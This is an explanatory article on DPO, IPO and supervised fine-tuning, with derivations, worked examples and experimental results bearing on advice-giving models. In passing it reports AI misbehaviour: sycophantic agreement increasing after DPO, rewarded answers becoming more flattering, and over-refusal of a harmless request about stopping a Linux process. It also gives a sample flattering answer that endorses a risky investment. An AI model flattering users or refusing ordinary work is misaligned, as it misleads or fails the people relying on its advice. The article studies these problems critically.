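# Preference optimisation (DPO and IPO) compared with supervised fine-tuning for models that give advice

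## What are supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation, and what is asked of a model that gives advice?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and preference optimisation are two ways to further train a language model that already writes fluent text. In SFT, developers supply questions with good answers, and training makes those answers more likely. In preference optimisation, they supply two answers to each question, with one marked as better, and training makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which researchers at Stanford introduced in 2023, is a widely used method. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) is a variant that aims to raise the better answer's relative likelihood by a fixed amount.

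Developers use these methods on general chatbots and on advice-giving models, meaning models whose answers people may act on in matters such as health, law, money or personal conduct.

### Answers as probabilities

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Software draws one, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the answer is complete. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product of many token probabilities. Such products are tiny, so researchers take the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum:

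log π(y | x) = log π(y₁ | x) + log π(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log π(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Here x is the question, y is an answer of n tokens, and π is the model. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, its probability is 0.09 and its log-probability is about −2.4. An answer of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.8, has a log-probability of about −45. Long answers usually have lower log-probabilities than short ones, even when every word is well chosen.

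Pretraining on trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In *Lecture 1* of his course on the training that follows, Nathan Lambert gives a base model and a further-trained model the same unfinished sentence about who was US president in 2006. The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B named George W. Bush, then continued with the governor of Florida and John McCain. The further-trained model, Tülu 3 405B, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped.

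SFT is normally the first step from one behaviour to the other. Its loss, the number that training tries to make small, is the negative log-probability of the example answers:

SFT loss = −Σ log π(y | x), summed over all example pairs of question x and answer y

The supervised fine-tuning loss weights every token equally, so a low probability on the right dose of a drug adds as much to the loss as an equally low probability on a comma. The loss also has no term for bad answers, which lose probability only because all the probabilities must add up to one.

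### What good advice requires

Advice has to be accurate, both in its facts and in how sure it sounds. It also has to be safe to follow. Its tone should fit the person and the occasion, since a question about a dying parent needs a different tone from one about a tax form. Finally, it has to comply with any rules set by law or by the organisation that runs the model. A bank, for example, might forbid its assistant to recommend specific securities.

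These demands conflict. A model can avoid all unsafe advice by declining to answer, but then it fails the many people with harmless questions. Lambert's example of this problem, called over-refusal, is a model that refuses to explain how to kill a Linux process (stop a running program).

In an example that later sections also use, a woman of 62 asks whether she should put all her savings into one technology share. One possible answer is: "That would tie your retirement to a single company. When do you plan to stop working, and do you have a pension or other income? One share can lose most of its value and never recover, and at 62 you have less time to earn the money back." This answer combines questions about her circumstances with an explanation of concentration risk, the danger of having so much money in one company that its losses could ruin you. Another possible answer is: "What an exciting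 step! Technology has done so well, and you've clearly thought about this. Trust your instincts and go for it!"

The second answer fails because it endorses a dangerous plan without knowing anything about the person's pension, debts or health, and because it never mentions the risk. Its English is fine, and its one factual claim may be true.

There is also more than one good reply. An experienced planner might begin with the risk and ask questions afterwards, ask only about her other income, or explain the problem and then suggest a regulated adviser. SFT on a single example raises the probability of that particular wording, but the model may not learn the judgement behind it.

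Likelihood is a poor guide to the quality of advice. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), which introduced DPO, gives the example of a misconception that half of all people hold. A useful model should be able to identify the misconception without repeating it in half of its answers, which is roughly what a faithful imitation of human writing would do. Similarly, a model that imitates what people write online may recommend technology shares because many people there are enthusiastic about them, whether or not the shares suit the person asking.

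### Learning from comparisons

A preference pair consists of a question and two answers, one marked chosen and the other rejected. In the savings example, the answer with the questions is chosen and the warm agreement is rejected. The marks may come from people or, as is now common, from another language model.

Pairs are practical because relative judgements of quality are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations, as Rafailov and colleagues note. Lambert makes the same point about poems, which are often easier to judge than to write. This holds only in part for advice. Most people can tell a rude answer from a polite one, but judging which of two confident answers about a drug interaction is right takes some medical knowledge. A lay judge who likes encouragement might well prefer the worse answer in the savings pair.

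To learn from such choices, researchers need a model of how the judges choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which supposes that every answer has a hidden score r, called its reward, and that the odds of preferring one answer depend on the difference between the scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50 per cent, a difference of 1 gives 73 per cent and a difference of 2 gives 88 per cent. So if 88 of 100 judges picked the careful answer about the savings, the formula would put its reward about 2 points above that of the warm one. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change the probability, so the data show only how far apart the rewards are, not how good either answer is. Both answers in a pair may be decent, or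 both may be bad.

The formula also assumes that everyone's choices reflect a single scale, so if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A must usually beat C. OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Techniques* (2025), a guide for developers, so recommends pairs whose ordering is consistent. But people who judge advice may not share one scale. If a doctor prefers the more cautious of two answers and a patient prefers the clearer one, the Bradley-Terry model treats their disagreement as noise around one true score.

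### The older route through reinforcement learning

Before DPO, the standard way to use preference pairs was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It has more moving parts than SFT. Rafailov and colleagues describe three phases:

1. Developers fine-tune the base model with SFT.
2. They sample pairs of answers from the SFT model, have people mark the better one, and train a second network, the reward model, to give each answer a score. Its loss is −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)), which is small when the chosen answer scores well above the rejected one.
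3. They let the language model write new answers, score them with the reward model, and adjust the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

Pairs whose answers come from the model in training, as in the second phase, are on-policy pairs.

In the third phase the model could drift a long way in pursuit of reward, so developers charge it for moving. The objective is to maximise

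average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The reference model π_ref is a frozen copy of the model, usually taken after SFT. Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it is the average of log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) over answers drawn from the new model, and it is zero if the two models agree exactly.

Suppose only two answers to the savings question existed and the reference model gave each a probability of one half. If training raised the careful answer to 90 per cent, the KL divergence would be about 0.37. Swapping the roles of the two models gives about 0.51, so KL divergence is not a true distance, though people often call it one. The setting β controls how strongly training penalises this divergence, and a larger β keeps the model closer to the reference model.

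The penalty is there because the reward model is reliable only on answers like those it was trained on, which matters a good deal for advice. A high score on a very different answer may mean little. Rafailov and colleagues add that the penalty keeps answers varied and stops the model from collapsing onto a few high-scoring replies. Lambert warns that even with the penalty, the score is only a stand-in for quality and can keep rising while answers become longer, more flattering or worse.

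InstructGPT, which OpenAI published in 2022 ahead of ChatGPT, made this recipe standard. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, puts its scale at roughly 10,000 examples for SFT, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. The recipe worked, but developers had to train several models and generate new answers throughout. DPO optimises the same objective with one loss computed directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model.

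### Where the methods sit in current training

DPO spread quickly because it was simple and needed little compute. Lambert roughly estimates that it reaches 80 per cent or more of the final performance, and he describes 2024 as the year it dominated open models. By 2025 it had become one of several training stages.

The best-documented case is Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, published the data and intermediate versions along with the final models. The team trained the base model further with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. For the 7-billion-parameter version that reasons at length before answering, they used about 2.3 million SFT examples, preference pairs chosen from a pool of 200,000, and about 105,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. In that last stage, the reward comes from automatic checks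 wherever possible, such as whether a sum is right or a program passes its tests. Advice can rarely be checked this way. For open-ended chat, the team had another language model grade the answers.

Scores after each stage show where the gains came, each figure being the average of three runs:

| Measure | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat, as a model judge rates it (AlpacaEval 2) | 43.9 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
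| Safety | 65.8 | 67.7 | 70.7 |
| Following checkable instructions (IFEval) | 77.9 | 75.9 | 88.2 |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | 74.9 | 74.8 | 77.8 |

DPO improved chat scores the most and barely improved scores on exam knowledge. The instruction-following score fell by two points before reinforcement learning raised it. None of these tests measures advice, and the preference pairs were aimed at reasoning, so the results are only weak evidence of what a bank or a clinic would see.

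The team also tried leaving stages out. On ten benchmarks, mostly of reasoning, mathematics and code, the model averaged 70.1 after SFT alone, 72.7 after SFT and DPO, 71.9 after SFT and reinforcement learning, and 74.1 after all three. These figures come from a single run, and another run might close the small gap between DPO and reinforcement learning. The team compared DPO with SFT more directly on an earlier version of the model. Further SFT on the chosen answers lowered its average from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the same answers, paired with ones from a much weaker model, raised it to 72.9.

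DPO had a drawback in at least one related experiment. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model wrongly agreed with users more than twice as often after the DPO stage as before it.

Training recipes have changed again since then. In a November talk, *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Lambert (2026) describes a pattern in which developers train many specialist models, largely by reinforcement learning, and then distil them into one. He cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that training after the base model, mostly reinforcement learning, rose from 5 per cent of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined compute in early 2024 to 55 per cent in late 2026. The leading companies do not publish full recipes, so outsiders cannot tell how much DPO-style preference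 optimisation they still use. The method is probably no longer central to training frontier models. It is now better suited to teams that adapt an existing model to a narrower job, as many advisory services do.

### DPO as a hosted service

Such teams have been able to use DPO as a paid service. OpenAI's guide recommends it where quality is subjective and several outputs could be valid, including for tone, politeness and style, and for compliance with legal, ethical and safety standards. It advises against DPO for teaching a completely new task, or where people have no clear preference. It recommends SFT on some of the preferred answers first, then DPO starting from the resulting model. OpenAI reasons that a model that already favours good answers needs smaller changes during DPO, which makes training steadier.

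This is a supplier's guidance, so it carries less weight than a controlled comparison. The same guide also lists tone among the strengths of SFT. Its worked example trains a support assistant for an invented company on pairs of gushing and curt replies, with no SFT version for comparison. The automatic grader gives top marks for enthusiasm, exclamation marks, empathy and proactive help. The reply that encourages the 62-year-old would score well above a sober one about concentration risk. The rubric may be fine for a shop's help desk, but an adviser trained towards it would be dangerous.

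OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access on 7 May 2026, and those that had not recently used a fine-tuned model lost it on 2 July. As of early December 2026, active existing customers can still start DPO jobs until 6 January 2027. OpenAI's *Direct preference optimization* page adds that GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and their fine-tuned versions will shut down on 14 January 2027.

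Google still documents an equivalent. Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* describes it as a way to capture subjective preferences that are hard to define through labels or SFT alone, and strongly recommends SFT on the preferred answers first. The announcement, *Preference tuning now available for Gemini 2.5 Flash models on Vertex AI*, identifies the method as DPO. The instructions in Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using preference tuning* now use Gemini 3.5 Flash. Microsoft offered DPO on several GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models as of May 2026. Microsoft's *Fine tuning overview* suggests DPO for safety, helpfulness and style, but advises most customers to start with SFT. It also lists adherence to company policy and regulation as a use of fine-tuning in general.

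Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft lists IPO among its methods, so teams that want to try it will generally have to download a model's weights and train the model with their own code and hardware.

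## How does DPO learn from pairs of answers?

Rafailov and colleagues derived the DPO loss from the RLHF objective in four steps, each with its own assumptions.

### From rewards to a loss on pairs

The derivation starts from the objective that RLHF already used, which is to find the model π that maximises

average r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

DPO assumes that a single score, the reward r, can express how good an answer is, and that KL divergence is a sensible penalty for moving away from the reference model. The reward can be any function.

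The second step solves this objective exactly. The best possible model is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Under π*, each answer's probability is its probability under the reference model, multiplied by a factor that grows with the answer's reward and divided by Z(x) so that the probabilities add up to one. The objective for each question then becomes β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*). Only the KL term depends on π. It is never negative, and it is zero only when π and π* are identical, so π* maximises the objective.

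Suppose again that the careful and warm answers are the only possible replies to the savings question, and that the reference model gives each a probability of one half. If 80 per cent of raters prefer the careful answer, its reward under the Bradley-Terry model is 1.39 higher than the warm answer's. With β = 1, the best model gives the careful answer 80 per cent of the time. With β = 0.1, a common setting, the odds in favour of the careful answer are about a million to one.

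This step assumes that the model can represent any probability distribution, which no real network can, and that β is above zero. An answer with zero probability under the reference model keeps zero probability, however high its reward.

Developers cannot use the formula directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer to the question. The third step therefore turns the formula round and expresses the reward in terms of the best model:

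r(x, y) = β · log[π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β · log Z(x)

The reference model must give every answer a nonzero probability, or the ratio is undefined. Rafailov and colleagues prove that this form can represent any reward function, up to a constant added to the rewards of all answers to the same question. This constant doesn't affect Bradley-Terry probabilities, so writing the reward this way loses no information that preference data could provide.

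The fourth step puts this expression into the Bradley-Terry model, which uses only the difference between two rewards. Both answers respond to the same question, so both rewards contain β log Z(x), and the term that nobody could compute cancels. What remains depends on the margin:

h = log[π(chosen | x) / π_ref(chosen | x)] − log[π(rejected | x) / π_ref(rejected | x)]

The probability that a rater prefers the chosen answer is then σ(βh), with the model in training standing in for π*. Training looks for the parameters that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising

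DPO loss = −log σ(βh), averaged over all pairs

The last step assumes that the raters' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. DPO's match with RLHF also assumes that the answers in the pairs came from the reference model.

### A worked example

Suppose the reference model assigns a log-probability of −20 to the careful answer about the savings and −18 to the warm one. These figures are invented and are closer to zero than they would be for real answers of that length. Before training, the model and the reference are the same, so h = 0 and the loss is −log σ(0) = 0.693.

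After some training, the log-probability of the careful answer has risen from −20 to −19, and that of the warm answer has fallen from −18 to −21. The changes are +1 and −3, so h = 1 − (−3) = 4. With β = 0.1, σ(0.4) is 0.599 and the loss is 0.513. The careful answer is now about seven times as probable as the warm one, up from about one-seventh as probable at the start.

Three quarters of the margin came from making the warm answer less likely. The loss would be the same if the careful answer had fallen by 2 and the warm one by 6, which matters later when training goes too far.

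### Why wrongly ordered pairs count most

Training changes the model's parameters in the direction that reduces the loss fastest, which is the opposite of the gradient. For one pair, the gradient is

−β · σ(−βh) · [∇ log π(chosen | x) − ∇ log π(rejected | x)]

The bracket contains one term that makes the chosen answer more likely and one that makes the rejected answer less likely. SFT on the chosen answer would use only the first of these, always at full strength. In DPO, the factor σ(−βh) scales both terms. With β = 0.1, it is 0.88 at h = −20, where the model has moved a long way towards the rejected answer. It is 0.50 at h = 0, 0.40 at the example's h = 4, and 0.12 at h = 20. Pairs the model has already learned therefore have little further influence.

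"Wrong" here means wrong relative to the reference model. At the start of training, every pair has a weight of 0.50, even if the model strongly favours the rejected answer in one pair and the chosen answer in another.

The reference model affects the gradient only through this weight, because its probabilities are frozen and contribute nothing to the bracket. If developers removed the weight, they would also remove the reference model, and nothing would reduce the downward push on rejected answers. Rafailov and colleagues tried such a method, called unlikelihood training, on summarising forum posts, and the resulting model wrote the word "when" dozens of times in a row.

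### How large a margin training aims for

Suppose many raters judge the same pair and a share p of them prefers the chosen answer. The average loss for that pair is

−p · log σ(βh) − (1 − p) · log σ(−βh)

This is smallest when σ(βh) = p, so that the model's implied preference matches the raters'. Solving for h gives the best margin:

h = (1/β) · ln(p / (1 − p))

| Share preferring the chosen answer | Best margin, β = 0.1 | Best margin, β = 0.5 |
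|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 13.9 | 2.8 |
| 0.99 | 46 | 9.2 |
| 1 | infinite | infinite |

The margin DPO aims for grows very quickly as raters approach unanimity. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, point out that a small rise in agreement near 100 per cent counts for as much as a much larger rise around 50 per cent. This is awkward for advice, because agreement is a poor measure of importance. Raters may all prefer an answer without spelling mistakes, yet split 80 to 20 over whether to warn a customer about concentration risk. DPO would then aim for a larger margin on the spelling than on the warning.

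When all raters prefer the same answer (p = 1), the DPO loss has no minimum at any finite margin. It keeps falling as the rejected answer's probability approaches zero, whatever the value of β. True unanimity is rare, but datasets often contain only one judgement per pair, so those pairs always look unanimous. Even with three raters per pair, if 80 per cent of all raters prefer one answer, all three would choose it about half the time. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (Hu, He and Wipf, 2024) shows that with one label per pair, the ideal solution to the DPO loss does not depend on the reference model, whatever the value of β.

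According to Azar and colleagues, RLHF is less prone to this problem because developers normally restrain the reward model during training, which keeps its scores finite. DPO has no separate reward model to restrain. IPO addresses the problem by setting a finite target for the margin.

In practice DPO models do not reach infinite margins, because training stops after a limited number of steps and the weight on each pair shrinks as its margin grows. The network also uses the same parameters for every pair, so conflicting judgements on similar questions partly cancel out. These limits help, but they break the assumption that the model can take any form. Hu and colleagues trained a toy model with three possible answers by DPO and by RLHF with the true reward. The two solutions were almost the same until the researchers added the same extra penalty to both, to imitate the limits of ordinary training.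 The solutions moved further apart as the penalty grew stronger. *Common Learning Constraints Alter Interpretations of Direct Preference Optimization* (Kong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) develops the same argument.

The mix of pairs also matters when the model is too simple to fit every preference at once. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example with three answers. When each of the three possible pairs appeared ten times, DPO gave the second answer the highest probability, 0.48, and raised the average reward. When one pair appeared 50 times and the others five times each, the second answer fell to last place, with 0.21, and the ranking was wrong. IPO made the same mistake. An advisory service whose data are mostly about tone could have a similar problem with its few pairs about safety, although large networks are far more flexible than this toy model.

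The derivation shows where the DPO loss comes from, but it does not guarantee that a real training run will match RLHF, so only experiments can show whether DPO works.

### What β controls

A larger β keeps the model closer to the reference model because it makes the optimal margin smaller. It also makes the weight on a pair fall faster as the margin grows. The weight reaches 0.1 at a margin of about 22 when β = 0.1, and at about 4.4 when β = 0.5.

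β also multiplies the whole gradient, so a larger value can make early steps bigger. This may be why *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) associates a larger β with overly aggressive updates, the reverse of the usual account. Common optimisers rescale their steps, which cancels much of this effect. In that study, which trained small models to detect paraphrases, β = 0.2 did best and the differences were modest.

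In DPO, β controls drift from the reference model only indirectly. In *Lecture 6* of his course, Lambert contrasts DPO with reinforcement learning that generates new answers during training and penalises the model for drift on each one. DPO's loss uses only the log-probabilities of the answers in its pairs, so the model can change on other questions without affecting the loss.

The same β also applies to every question. Suppose the reference model already gives the careful answer 80 per cent of the time, and 80 per cent of raters prefer that answer. With β = 1, DPO's best solution still raises the figure to 94 per cent. Hu and colleagues treat this as a defect, and prove under fairly mild assumptions that neither DPO nor IPO can improve a model where it is poor without moving it away from the raters' proportions where it already matched them. But matching those proportions is a strange goal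 for advice, as the earlier example of a common misconception showed.

Values of β are hard to compare across papers because some use different versions of the loss. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summaries, and *GAW-PO* (2026) still uses 0.1 for its DPO baseline. Ettinger and colleagues used 5 for Olmo 3, but their version of the loss divides each answer's log-probability change by its number of tokens. If both answers are 50 tokens long, their β of 5 equals 0.1 in the original loss, and if both are 200 tokens long, it equals 0.025.

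### Why the reference is usually the SFT model

DPO preserves much of the reference model's behaviour, so the reference should already answer questions well. The SFT model does, and it often generated the answers in the pairs, as the derivation assumes. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes the SFT model as the standard choice of reference in practice.

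When the answers came from another model, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tuned their own model on the chosen answers and used the fine-tuned model as the reference. This makes the reference model more likely to produce answers like those in the pairs.

The quality of the SFT stage affects the results of DPO. *Implicit Reward as the Bridge* (2025) reports an experiment with gentler SFT on Llama 3 and Mistral base models, followed by DPO with unchanged settings. The SFT models improved moderately, and the models after DPO improved considerably more.

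A poor reference model can also leave the rejected answer more probable than the preferred one after training. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, stress that DPO's objective measures how much the preferred answer gains on the rejected one relative to the reference, not which answer ends up more probable. Suppose the careful answer has 200 tokens and the warm one 40, and the reference gives every token a probability of 0.8. The careful answer then starts about 36 behind in log-probability, only because it is longer. If 80 per cent of raters prefer it and β = 0.1, it gains 13.9 on the warm answer at DPO's optimum, which still leaves it about 22 behind.

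DPO can leave the chosen answer less probable than the rejected one, because the algebra never requires the chosen answer to end up ahead. With ideal data and an unrestricted model, RLHF would leave it exactly as far behind, so Yang and colleagues go too far when they conclude that the two methods pursue different objectives in such cases. A lower probability for one long text also doesn't mean that the model rarely gives careful advice, because a long answer can be worded in many more ways than a short one. They are still right to warn that the loss can fall steadily while the model goes on favouring bad answers, so developers need to read what it writes.

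### The original experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO in 2023 on three tasks, using models of up to 6 billion parameters, which are very small by current standards. They mainly compared it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF.

In the most controlled test, a model had to continue film reviews in a positive tone, and an automatic classifier supplied the true reward. Across 22 training runs with various methods and settings, DPO achieved the highest reward for any given KL divergence from the reference model. It also beat a version of PPO that had direct access to the classifier.

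GPT-4 judged each model's summaries of Reddit posts against summaries written by people. At their best settings, DPO won about 61 per cent of these comparisons and PPO won 57 per cent. Further SFT on the chosen summaries barely improved the starting model. Human judges preferred DPO to PPO in 58 per cent of direct comparisons. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, DPO won 36 per cent of comparisons with human-written summaries and PPO won 26 per cent.

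The dialogue test is closest to advice, since its questions included requests for help with relationships. Among methods with modest computing needs, only DPO beat the dataset's chosen answers, again with GPT-4 as judge. Drawing 128 answers from an SFT model and keeping the one a reward model scored highest did about as well, but needed far more computation per question. The team had no working PPO model to compare. Hu and colleagues also note that the test covered helpfulness but not harmlessness.

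An answer can win a comparison judged by GPT-4 despite containing a factual error. In one published example, a user asked for help with an essay on the American civil rights movement. The dataset's chosen answer was a question about what the user wanted to write about. The DPO model generated a long paragraph that wrongly described African Americans as the dominant racial and ethnic group in the United States at the time. GPT-4 rated the DPO answer higher because it was more detailed.

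### Why learning rates are far lower than in SFT

The learning rate sets how far each update moves the model's parameters. Rafailov and colleagues used 1 × 10⁻⁶ for DPO, while 2 × 10⁻⁵ is common for SFT. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* used 5 × 10⁻⁶ for SFT and 1 × 10⁻⁶ for DPO on the same family of models. Ettinger and colleagues used lower rates of 7 × 10⁻⁸ and 8 × 10⁻⁸ for the Olmo 3 models that reason at length.

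DPO starts from a model that already answers well. Its margin also adds up changes over every token, so small changes can produce a large margin. If both answers have 200 tokens, a margin of 14 requires each token's log-probability to rise by only 0.035 in the preferred answer and fall by the same amount in the rejected one. In the preferred answer, a token with a probability of 0.80 would rise to about 0.83.

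Large steps are also riskier in DPO than in SFT, because DPO lowers the log-probability of rejected answers, which can fall without limit, while the log-probabilities that SFT raises cannot exceed zero. Rejected answers also consist mostly of ordinary, useful English. When each pair has a single label, training can keep lowering the loss indefinitely, so a low learning rate and a short run do much of what β does in the derivation, which is to keep the model close to the reference model. Ettinger and colleagues found that performance rose and then fell with further training, and that the peak depended on the task, so they tried several learning rates and amounts of data.

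The 2023 paper reported good results with almost no tuning, but later evidence is less reassuring. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models of five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on the public Olmo 3 data. They used a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ for SFT. For DPO, they tried rates from 1 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻⁶ at every size, plus other values that looked promising for particular sizes.

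At 4 billion parameters, the best DPO setting improved on the SFT model by 176 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 73 per cent of comparisons. The worst setting scored 295 points below the best, which put it below the SFT model. The best learning rate was generally lower for larger models, and settings that worked well for one model size or set of pairs did not reliably work for another.

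Developers cannot find good settings from the loss alone. Mahadik and colleagues found almost no relation between the DPO loss on held-out pairs and performance on other tests. For the smallest model, the setting with the lowest loss had the worst chat results. Short trial runs were more useful, because the ranking of settings after 20 to 30 per cent of training roughly matched the final ranking.

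The best learning rate also depends on the test. For the 4-billion-parameter model, chat quality was best at 4 × 10⁻⁷, while scores on a group of fixed tests that included truthfulness, science and mathematics were highest at 2 × 10⁻⁶. A team that tunes an adviser only on how people or models rate its answers may therefore choose a learning rate that makes it less accurate.

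## How does IPO differ from DPO?

IPO uses the same preference pairs, reference model and margin as DPO, but its loss is lowest at a finite margin. Azar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed it in October 2023, starting from a general objective that covers both methods.

### One objective, two functions

Let μ be the source of the answers that raters compare, such as an earlier version of the model. Azar and colleagues consider training that maximises

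average Ψ(P(y preferred to y′)) − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where y comes from the model in training and y′ comes from μ. The function Ψ (psi) turns the probability that raters prefer y into a value for training to maximise. It can be any function that never decreases. The setting τ controls the KL penalty, as β does in DPO.

DPO corresponds to setting Ψ to the log-odds, Ψ(q) = log(q / (1 − q)). If the Bradley-Terry model holds, the log-odds that raters prefer y to y′ are r(y) − r(y′). The average over y′ is then the reward of y minus a constant, so the objective reduces to the RLHF objective that DPO optimises.

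The log-odds rise to infinity as q approaches 1, while the KL penalty stays finite. If the reference model assigns a probability of one half to the careful answer about the savings, a model that always gives that answer has a KL divergence of 0.69. Even with τ = 10, the penalty is 6.9, which cannot offset an infinite gain. In DPO, near-unanimous labels therefore outweigh the penalty, however large τ is.

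IPO uses the identity function, Ψ(q) = q, so the first term becomes the model's win rate, the share of comparisons it would win against answers from μ. A win rate cannot exceed 1, so a large enough τ always keeps the model near the reference. IPO also doesn't need the Bradley-Terry assumption, because a win rate exists even when raters' choices do not fit a single scale.

### The squared loss

At the best solution to the IPO objective, the margin between two answers is the difference between their average win rates, divided by τ. Developers do not know these win rates, but Azar and colleagues prove that training on individual recorded choices leads to the same solution on average. Each pair counts twice. With the chosen answer first, the target for the margin is 1/τ, and with the rejected answer first, it is 0. Averaging the two squared errors gives, apart from a constant,

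IPO loss = (h − 1/(2τ))², averaged over all pairs

With τ = 0.1, the target is 5:

| Margin h | DPO loss, β = 0.1 | IPO loss, τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 25 |
| 4 | 0.513 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.474 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.371 | 9 |
| 20 | 0.127 | 225 |

When the margin h is 4, both losses push it up. When h is 8, IPO pushes it back towards 5, while DPO still pushes it up.

The gradient of the IPO loss for one pair is

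2(h − 1/(2τ)) · [∇ log π(chosen | x) − ∇ log π(rejected | x)]

IPO and DPO have the same bracket and differ only in the factor in front of it. DPO's weight on a pair cannot exceed 1, however strongly the model favours the rejected answer. IPO's factor grows in proportion to the distance from the target, and at h = −20 it is five times as large as at h = 0. A pair with swapped labels therefore has much more influence in IPO than in DPO if the model strongly favours the answer wrongly labelled as rejected.

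Like DPO's loss, IPO's does not control how the model reaches the margin, so both answers could become less likely. It also does not determine what happens to answers that nobody compared. Azar and colleagues prove that the loss has a single best solution if the compared answers cover everything the reference model can produce. They also give a counterexample with three possible answers, of which raters see only two. The loss fixes the ratio between the probabilities of those two, but the third can have any probability. Preference data for a language model cover a tiny fraction of its possible answers, so a finite margin is a weaker safeguard in practice than in theory.

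### How rater agreement changes the target

If a share p of raters prefers the chosen answer, the average IPO loss for the pair is

p · (h − 1/(2τ))² + (1 − p) · (h + 1/(2τ))²

and the best margin is (2p − 1)/(2τ). It grows in a straight line with agreement:

| Share preferring the chosen answer | DPO, β = 0.1 | IPO, τ = 0.1 | IPO, τ = 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 4.1 | 1 | 4 |
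| 0.8 | 13.9 | 3 | 12 |
| 0.99 | 46 | 4.9 | 19.6 |
| 1 | infinite | 5 | 20 |

Setting β and τ to the same number does not make DPO and IPO train equally strongly. When raters are almost evenly split, the target margin for IPO with τ = 0.1 is only a quarter of that for DPO with β = 0.1. With τ = 0.025, the two methods have similar targets up to about 80 per cent agreement and diverge only above that. An experiment that sets both β and τ to 0.1 therefore partly compares gentler training (IPO) with stronger training (DPO).

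IPO cannot recover information that the labels lack. If 80 per cent of all raters would prefer the careful answer but the dataset has only one rater's choice, IPO's target for that pair is 5 instead of 3. DPO's error is much larger, because its target is infinite instead of 13.9.

### Tests on toy problems

Azar and colleagues tested IPO on bandit problems, in which a model chooses among a few fixed actions and writes no text. In the simplest case, there are two actions, the reference model gives each a probability of one half, and raters always prefer the first. DPO's solution always chooses the first action, whatever the value of τ. IPO's solution chooses it 51 per cent of the time with τ = 10, 62 per cent with τ = 1 and 99.3 per cent with τ = 0.1. Changing τ therefore changes the result under IPO, although at 0.1 IPO is almost as one-sided as DPO.

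The researchers then trained small models with three actions for 18,000 steps, repeating each run ten times. In one dataset, each pair of actions appeared once and one action won both of its comparisons. DPO gave that action all the probability at every value of τ, while IPO stayed closer to the reference when τ was large. They also report that DPO pushed the probability of an action that never won to zero, while IPO did not. Answers that never win are common in real data, where most answers appear only once. An answer to a tax question may be good even if it lost its only comparison.

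A final test used four actions with less orderly preferences. The fourth action beat each of the others 75 per cent of the time. The first beat the second 99 per cent of the time but lost to the third and fourth 75 per cent of the time. Azar and colleagues report that, with τ = 0.1, IPO favoured the fourth action and DPO favoured the first. They attribute the difference to DPO's sensitivity to the 99 per cent figure.

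That explanation is doubtful. If every pair appears equally often and the reference is uniform, the DPO loss is lowest when each action's average win rate under the model matches its actual win rate. The fourth action wins 75 per cent of its comparisons with the others and the first wins about 50 per cent, so DPO should also rank the fourth action first. The reported result probably depends on which comparisons the researchers sampled or how they trained the model.

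The other tests show that IPO avoids DPO's extreme solutions in simple settings, but the paper leaves experiments on language models to future work.

### The same target for a typo and a dangerous recommendation

With one label per pair, IPO has the same target for every pair. Suppose the rejected answer in one pair has a spelling mistake, and the rejected answer in another tells the 62-year-old to put everything into one company's shares. With τ = 0.1, the target is 5 for both.

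Rho (2025) argues in *Margin Adaptive DPO* that IPO's uniform target holds the model back on pairs with a clear winner and exaggerates slight preferences. The target corresponds to a reward difference of 0.5, which under the Bradley-Terry model means that about 62 per cent of raters prefer the winning response. IPO therefore treats a 55 per cent preference as stronger than it is, and a 95 per cent preference as much weaker than it is.

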